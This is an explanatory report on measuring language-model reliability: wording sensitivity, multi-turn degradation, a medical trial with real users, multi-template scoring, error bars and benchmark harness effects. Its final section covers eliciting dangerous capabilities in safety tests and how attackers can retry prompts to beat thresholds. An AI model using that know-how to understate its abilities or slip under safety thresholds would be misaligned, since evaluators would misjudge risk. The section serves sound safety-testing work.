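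Because $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is a ratio of averages, opposite changes in answers cancel out. In the earlier example with four questions, it would be 1, indicating perfect robustness. The measured losses are therefore real, but a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that rephrasing makes no difference.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Reliability might improve with ability, without any separate effort, since a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 90% to 99%, its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, rises from 43% to 92%. More capable models may also be better at checking their own work, which would let them benefit from retries without a separate checker.

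Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model, but say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve. As long as models make errors, two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable.

Evidence on self-checking is encouraging but incomplete. Huang and colleagues gave ten models completed audit spreadsheets and asked them to find and correct errors. After Claude Opus 5.5's review, the share of spreadsheets that passed every check rose from 28.9% to 62.2%. More than a third still had at least one error, and reviews made some spreadsheets worse. The same model achieved 69.2% when it filled in the spreadsheets itself, though a single review of 45 files is too small a test to establish a seven-point difference.

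Newer models are not always more consistent when they repeat a task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 82.6% and had a pass^3 of 75.1%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 80.3% and had a pass^3 of 70.5%. The much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano had a proportionally larger drop than either, from an average of 63.1% to a pass^3 of 52.4%.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) accepts a pass on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing computer commands, only if the agent also meets several other conditions, such as keeping its result in the same score band across five runs. The share of passes that met every condition rose from 10.5% for GPT-Sol to 37.8% for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that reliability is improving, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Even Claude Fable 5.1, with 43 passes, failed the repeatability condition on 21 of them.

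## What happens when real users and real work replace test questions?

In most of the tests so far, a researcher wrote out a complete task for the model. Someone who feels ill has no prepared description to give it and may not know which symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised University of Oxford trial that studied this situation with 1,298 adults in the UK.

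### A medical trial with and without a model

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions that led them to choose it. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

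Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds that these users had of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

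Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap is much smaller for the choice of response, which doesn't have this problem because everyone had to pick one option.

### Where the right answers got lost

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the full scenario. Many participants then left that condition out of their final answer.

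The models' suggestions help explain this second loss. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Participants had gone to the model for medical judgement, but they still had to judge for themselves which of its suggestions were right.

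To examine the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on the incidental detail "Saudi Arabia". Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. This looks like sensitivity to wording, but it could also be chance because each user got only one reply.

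The trial doesn't show how much of this first loss came from wording and how much from missing information, because going from the full scenario to a conversation changed the words, the amount of information and the number of messages all at once. The task was also difficult in itself. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong response 44% of the time, and clearer communication would not have fixed those errors.

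Two kinds of test without real users would have missed most of this. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. It also did well on different scenarios from the ones people did well on.

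Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would do with a model from late 2026. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms or suggest fewer wrong conditions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) provides some newer evidence, using real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, while GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 scored higher on both questions, but its lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Scores may have fallen because the follow-up questions were harder, though, and they measure the quality of the models' answers, not what patients did after reading them.

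### Repeating a prompt doesn't test its wording

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tried to measure how often two patients would get different advice for similar descriptions. The study replaced medical terms with synonyms or rearranged sentences in 100 exam questions. The measured effects are small, although the abstract warns of dangerous changes in advice. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with rearranged sentences.

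It isn't clear whether a "valid" response has to be correct, but it probably doesn't, since ClinicalBERT, a much older and smaller model that Alkaeed used without further training, also scored 99.0%. Some of the changes also altered the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Because the models are also old, the study adds little to what Brittlebench found about typos and paraphrases.

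*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested newer models on a task from cancer research. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received a table of 127 genes and had to choose the 20 most promising for further study. With the temperature at 0, each model's list was identical across all ten runs of one prompt, so a researcher might reasonably trust it.

Riasat then compared two prompts. One told the model to consider both the size of each gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence. The other told it to rank mainly by the size of the effect, using the statistical evidence only to break ties. The table shows how many genes each model listed under both prompts.

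| Model | Genes in both lists, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 |

Riasat describes this as a minor change of wording but acknowledges that it may also shift the task. It clearly does, because the prompts give different rules for ranking. Gemini 3 may have chosen different genes because it followed each rule closely, and Claude Opus 4.5 may have given identical lists because it ignored the difference. The comparison is therefore not evidence that models react to meaningless details.

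Running one prompt ten times shows how much chance affects the answer to that prompt, but not what answer a colleague would get by wording it differently. A consistent answer can also be a bad one. On another ranking prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 consistently returned about 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

### When a request arrives in pieces

Many of the patients in the Oxford trial gave only some of their symptoms at first. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how 15 models handle requests that arrive gradually like this. They split 600 complete requests into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

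One request is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. If the model receives the melting rate last, it may already have answered "three hours". To reach the right answer, five hours, it has to discard its earlier work, which is still in the prompt.

The team also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message, which keeps the rewording but removes the delay. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

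| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms when the pieces arrived separately. GPT-4.1's score fell by 38%, or 27 points. With all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so rewording explains only a small part of the drop. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model could answer after each message and succeeded if any answer was right.

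The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run. When the team repeated a conversation ten times, the best runs scored only 16% lower than the best runs with the complete request, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 with the complete request, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the pieces arrived separately. A small early difference can grow over a conversation, as it can in long written reasoning.

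Laban and colleagues trace the failures, which appeared with as few as two messages, to several behaviours. The models answered too soon, filled gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own earlier answers. They also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions, and gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation.

On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the pieces of the request separately and 76.6 when the user also repeated them all at the end. It scored 90.9 when given the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier exchange therefore seems to lower the score even after the model has everything it needs, which is a good reason to start a new conversation with a summary of the request.

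### Do newer models still have this problem?

Newer models still lose accuracy, though the loss varies a great deal. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated its test on them and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% before. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Conversation length is a separate problem from how information arrives. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use evidence from earlier in a very long conversation. GPT-5 kept 94.0% of the answers it had originally got right, while open models did much worse. So a strong model can handle a long conversation and still go wrong in a short one if it commits to an answer too early.

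Training can correct much of that habit. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models to wait for the whole request and then answer as they would a single complete message. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on requests given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute more of the drop in performance to the simulated users, who never correct a wrong assumption. They argue that a provisional answer is a sensible response to an incomplete request, and that a real user would object if it were wrong. They report that adding a second model to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction recovers much of the lost performance.

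Their criticism of the simulation is fair, but it isn't clear which way real users would change the result. Some participants in the Oxford trial steered the model away from mistakes. Others never supplied the missing symptoms, whereas Laban's simulated users could eventually provide every piece of information.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the information needed to identify the user's intention is missing. That argument doesn't fit this test, because the model has received every piece of information by the last message, and the same pieces are usually enough when given in one message. They also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models of different sizes as evidence, but the models in Laban's table kept roughly 60% of their scores and lost roughly 40%.

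### Separating rewording from delay

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (September 2026) applied the method to models that search a collection of documents before they answer. They turned 750 questions that each need facts from more than one document into conversations, and tested ten models with seven search methods. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had said so far. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores and lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, but its answers varied nearly twice as much between runs.

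The table breaks down the loss for some of the search methods. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer. A negative loss means a gain in score.

| Search method | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over messages | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense search, which compares vectors | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG, which has a model pick out names first | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
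| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Rewording the questions lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points across all seven search methods, and spreading the pieces over several messages recovered 0.6 points. This is nearly the reverse of Laban's result. Much of the difference comes from the search step. With BM25, the software found 45.6% of the relevant passages for the original questions but only 18.6% for the conversational version, because BM25 depends on matching exact words. Spreading the pieces over several messages let the software search several more times, so it found some of the passages it had missed.

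The extra searches can hide a problem with the conversation. When Handa and Azad looked only at cases where the software had found every relevant passage both ways, answers in the conversations still scored 11.6 points lower. If a system fails after a customer rephrases a question, the company should therefore check what the search returned before rewriting the model's instructions.

### From requests to paid projects

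Finishing a freelance project may require many decisions that no short test question covers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

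The 2025 result was strong evidence that high test scores overstated how useful agents were for whole projects. That same year, GPT-4.1 scored above 90% on four of Laban's six tasks when given complete requests. The rise to 41.3% shows that the gap was not permanent and that the old figure does not describe current agents. But most projects still fall short of professional work, so a high score on short questions is still a poor reason to expect an agent to complete a whole project.

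Whether a 41.3% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to find the successes. Suppose checking a project takes a tenth of the time needed to do it, and someone has to redo every failure from scratch. Checking 100 projects then takes as long as doing ten. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client would save the work of 2.5 projects but lose time overall. At 41.3%, the net saving would be about 31 projects. The saving would be larger if some failures needed only small repairs, which a count of complete successes doesn't measure.

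The rise also has no single known cause. The agents of 2025 and 2026 differ in their weights, and may differ in their tools, their instructions and the time they spend on a project. The success rates don't reveal how much each of these contributed. They also don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would succeed on the same projects again, or how often it would succeed if the client described the work badly. (Whether such tests measure what they claim to is a wider question.)

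### Finding the cause of a failure

The appliance company can separate these causes better than a total score does, because it can rerun its own failures. Suppose a customer writes "My blender died", then "I've only had it a week", and finally "I'd like my money back". The sorter labels the conversation "fault", although the company's rule makes it a refund request. Staff could change one thing at a time:

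1. Run the same conversation again several times. If the label varies, chance plays a part.
2. Put the customer's three messages into one new prompt, without the model's earlier replies. If the label is now right, the model probably settled on an answer too early.
3. Reword the messages without adding any facts. If this changes the label consistently, the model is sensitive to the wording.
4. Add information that the model didn't have, such as the company's refund rule or the customer's order record. If this fixes the label, the original prompt was incomplete.

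If nothing helps, the ticket may be too hard for the model, or staff may disagree about the correct label. If the label was right but a clerk sent the ticket to a technician anyway, the company needs to change how it presents the label to staff. One ticket is not enough to identify a pattern, so staff should repeat these checks on a few dozen failures and rerun the regression test before keeping any change.

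## How should a score be measured when wording matters?

The appliance company can rerun failed tickets to learn why its sorter went wrong, but it needs a score to choose between models, and a score from one template may not hold for another. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) argued that testers should run every model with many templates and summarise the results in a way that suits their purpose.

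### Many templates instead of one

The team had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 language tasks. An annotator read them and kept about 4,400. For 14 more tasks, the team used paraphrases that other researchers had written by hand. The main test covered 16 open models from 2023 or earlier, the largest with 15 billion weights, and produced about 6.5 million answers. A smaller test added four OpenAI models, up to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

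The team used Kendall's W to check whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. W is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. With this many templates, it nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of them. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates gave rankings that disagreed more than they agreed, but this is less surprising given that a typical task had more than 10,000 pairs.

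Some of the variation probably came from the scoring. In one task, models had to pick which of two words rhymes with a third. Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B came first, with 74%, when each model used its best template, but they averaged only 17% and 15% across all templates. Guessing would score about 50%, so under many templates the models must have given replies that the scoring script didn't recognise as correct. The study doesn't show how much the rankings would have changed if a language model had judged the replies instead.

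The benchmarks' original instructions also tended to inflate scores. With them, the OpenAI models scored above their average across the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. Including paraphrases that the annotator had rejected barely changed the models' ranking. Rank correlations were about 0.95 or higher, excluding one task whose scoring script seemed faulty. A tester who only wants a ranking can therefore skip most of the checking of paraphrases.

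### Which summary answers which question

Suppose the appliance company tests three models with ten templates each and gets these results:

| Model | Best template | Average | Score that nine of the ten templates reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 86% | 76% |
| B | 94% | 90% | 83% |
| C | 89% | 88% | 87% |

Each column has a different winner. A company that will tune one template and use it for every ticket should look at the best score, which favours model A. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this measure for developers who build a model into a particular product. They also advise testing the highest-scoring template on held-out examples.

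The average, which favours model B, suits a tester who doesn't know which template people will use. A laboratory publishing scores for a new model is in this position, and so is the company if it lets every department write its own instructions.

For a product that does many jobs, such as a general chatbot, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score:

$$\text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\big)$$

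Model A gets 0.96 × 0.90, or 0.86, and model B gets 0.94 × 0.96, or 0.90. The formula is convenient, but the weight it gives to peak accuracy and steadiness is arbitrary, and a business might value them differently.

None of these measures shows how badly a model could score with an unlucky template. If some tickets report kettles that caught fire, and each regional office words its own instructions, the company may care most about the office with a poor template. The score that nine templates in ten reach is a better guide to that office's results, and it favours model C. The lowest score is less useful because it can only fall as the tester adds templates, just as FormatSpread's gap can only widen. The score that nine in ten reach is a percentile, which stabilises as the number of templates grows.

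Testers should vary whatever will vary in use. If the company uses a fixed prompt template, the remaining variation comes from the customers, so testers should paraphrase the tickets instead of the instructions.

### Estimating the range from a fraction of the runs

Testing 100 templates on 200 labelled tickets takes 20,000 model calls. With 200 input tokens and 500 reasoning tokens per call, that would cost about $430 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates the results from a small share of those calls.

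PromptEval borrows item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. In its simplest form, a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends only on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. PromptEval treats templates as the pupils. If $\theta_i$ is the quality of template $i$ and $b_j$ is the difficulty of ticket $j$, the chance of a correct label is

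$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Suppose an easy ticket has a difficulty of −1 and the blender ticket has a difficulty of 2.5. With a template of quality 3, the model would get the easy ticket right 98% of the time and the blender ticket right 62% of the time. With a template of quality 1.5, the figures are 92% and 27%. A mistake on the easy ticket is therefore stronger evidence of a bad template than a mistake on the blender ticket.

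For the ticket sorter, the method would work like this:

1. Run 800 of the 20,000 combinations, chosen at random, so that each template labels about eight tickets and each ticket gets about four labels.
2. Find the qualities and difficulties that best fit the results.
3. Use the formula to predict the result for every combination that the company didn't run.
4. Average the real and predicted results for each template, then read off the median, the tenth percentile or any other summary.

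Eight tickets are too few to measure a template well on their own, since one mistake changes its score by 12.5 points. The method improves the estimate by also using other templates' results on the same tickets. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated percentiles across 100 templates with one to four times as many evaluations as testing a single template takes. The company's 800 calls would cost about $17, though with only 200 tickets the estimates would be rough.

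The formula gives each template a single quality value, so it can't represent a template that works well for refunds but badly for faults. In Sadrieh's experiments, the particular pairing of phrasing and example mattered a great deal. If the effects of these pairings average out over many tickets, PromptEval can still estimate a template's average score, but it can't predict which tickets the template will get wrong.

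### Error bars

An error bar shows how far a score might be off by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that researchers should apply ordinary experimental statistics to model evaluations, so that readers know how precise a score is. When wording matters, the error bar has to account for the choice of prompt template as well as the choice of questions and random variation between runs.

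If $n$ tickets each go through $m$ templates $r$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{QP}^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nmr}$$

Here $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance due to the tickets' difficulty, and $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between the templates' true averages. $\sigma_{QP}^2$ comes from particular pairings of ticket and template, and $\sigma_R^2$ from chance differences between runs. The second term doesn't depend on the number of tickets, $n$, so with one template, the company can't reduce it by labelling more tickets.

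Suppose the sorter averages 92% across all reasonable templates, and individual templates' averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. Let the other three variances be 0.045 for difficulty, 0.018 for pairings and 0.0097 for chance. The table shows the standard error for several ways of running the test.

| Test | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tickets, one template | 200 | 3.6 points |
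| 200 tickets, one template, ten runs of each | 2,000 | 3.5 points |
| 20,000 tickets, one template | 20,000 | 3.0 points |
| 200 tickets, a new random template for each | 200 | 1.9 points |
| 200 tickets, each with the same ten templates | 2,000 | 1.8 points |

Drawing a new template for each ticket helps much more than labelling a hundred times as many tickets, and it requires no extra calls. Mizrahi and colleagues used the same approach to estimate averages for the OpenAI models without paying for every combination.

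Repeating the runs barely improves the average, but it helps when studying individual tickets. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses repeated answers to estimate the chance that a model gets each question right. It also points out that, for a single model, the item response theory formula expresses the same chance in a different form.

All the errors in the table are for the average across templates. If the company has settled on one template, it only needs to know how well that one works, and testing it on 200 tickets gives a standard error of 1.9 points. A conventional calculation gives this same error bar, which is too narrow for estimating how the model would do with a different template.

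To compare two models, the company should test both on the same tickets with the same templates and calculate the error of the difference between their scores. Hard tickets lower both scores, so much of their effect cancels out. Template effects cancel less, because a template that suits one model may not suit the other.

### When the test setup hides an ability

Averaging over templates doesn't help if they all share a fault. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large the resulting error can be. Its grid games come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the aim by making moves. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline, based on the number of moves people needed.

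In ARC-AGI-3, each move in a game requires a new call to the model. The software that runs the test, called the harness, controls how much of the game so far goes into the prompt. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test and 13.3% on a public set of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low scores to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

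OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but it uses the same settings in its own products, so the score is a reasonable guide to what its customers get.

ARC Prize replied that its standard approach, which uses no provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was reporting two scores, one from its standard harness and one from a provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at different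 levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but hardly matters with the adapter. A tester who varied only the effort would therefore reach opposite conclusions about its importance depending on the harness. The adapter also achieved its higher scores for less money. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

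Mixing the two kinds of score can make progress look even faster than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the use of the 99.9% figure when the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. The 62.7% score is the fairer one to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and it still shows a very large gain in about two months.

The gap remained in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's results table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. This is presumably an adapter score, since the table lists Gemini 4 Argon's adapter score of 97.5% rather than its standard score of 49.8%. If so, the order of the top two models depends on the harness.

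These changes go beyond wording, because the standard harness leaves out information that the model has already worked out. A company that plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's settings should give more weight to the adapter score. The standard score is more useful for comparing how well different models perform with the same minimal help, and it is still far enough below the maximum to distinguish the leading models.

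### Does the benchmark measure what it claims to?

ARC-AGI-3's standard harness tests both learning the rules of a game and writing notes that will be useful later. Whether note-taking belongs in the test depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize includes it because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can infer rules would regard note-taking as a distraction.

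Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. It warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading, and that tasks weakly linked to the ability they are supposed to represent can lead to unsupported scientific claims and bad policy. It calls for better reporting and provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

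More templates and narrower error bars can't correct for an unrepresentative test set. If the company's 200 test tickets all come from customers who write clearly, 100 templates will give a precise estimate of how well the sorter handles clear tickets. The company would still have to show that the result applies to its other tickets, for example by labelling a random sample of last month's tickets and comparing the scores.

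### Low scores in safety tests

Laboratories and governments also test whether models have dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A success shows that the model can do the task, provided it hadn't already seen the answer, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, different tools or more attempts. Finding a setup that brings out what a model can do is called elicitation.

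GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much a score can depend on the harness. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 95.35% with the same model. In their harness, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against past moves and uses it to plan. They reran games with more reasoning if the first score was below 80 and kept the better result. This raises the score somewhat but can't account for most of the 82-point gain over the official harness.

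The games are harmless, but suppose a laboratory had a similar test for a dangerous ability and required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50%. The model would have needed those safeguards under the third setup but not under the first two, even though its weights were the same in all three.

The third score arguably reflects the harness as well as the model. ARC Prize makes this point about another harness that let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own tools, calling the results the combined performance of the model and its tools. This reservation is important when comparing models, or when comparing a model with people who had no such tools, but it matters less for judging danger because a person who wants to misuse a model can use tools too.

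For misuse, the best score across prompts is more relevant than the average. The appliance company worried about unlucky templates, but someone with harmful aims can try many prompts and keep whatever works. They can also make repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. An average of 5% would be reassuring only if the person couldn't recognise a success or couldn't keep trying.

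A tester who wants to rule out an ability should therefore try several prompts and levels of reasoning effort, give the model the tools an attacker could have, and keep its earlier reasoning available during long tasks. Reading the transcripts of failures is also worthwhile, since OpenAI found the fault in the harness by examining GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. If the model failed because a reply was cut short or the software misread its answer, the tester should fix the problem and rerun the task.

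Searching can't prove that no better setup exists, but testers can report what they tried and whether their last few changes still raised the score. If scores were still rising when the money ran out, the highest score is a lower limit on what the model can do. A decision that depends on the model staying below a threshold then needs a margin in case someone finds a better setup.
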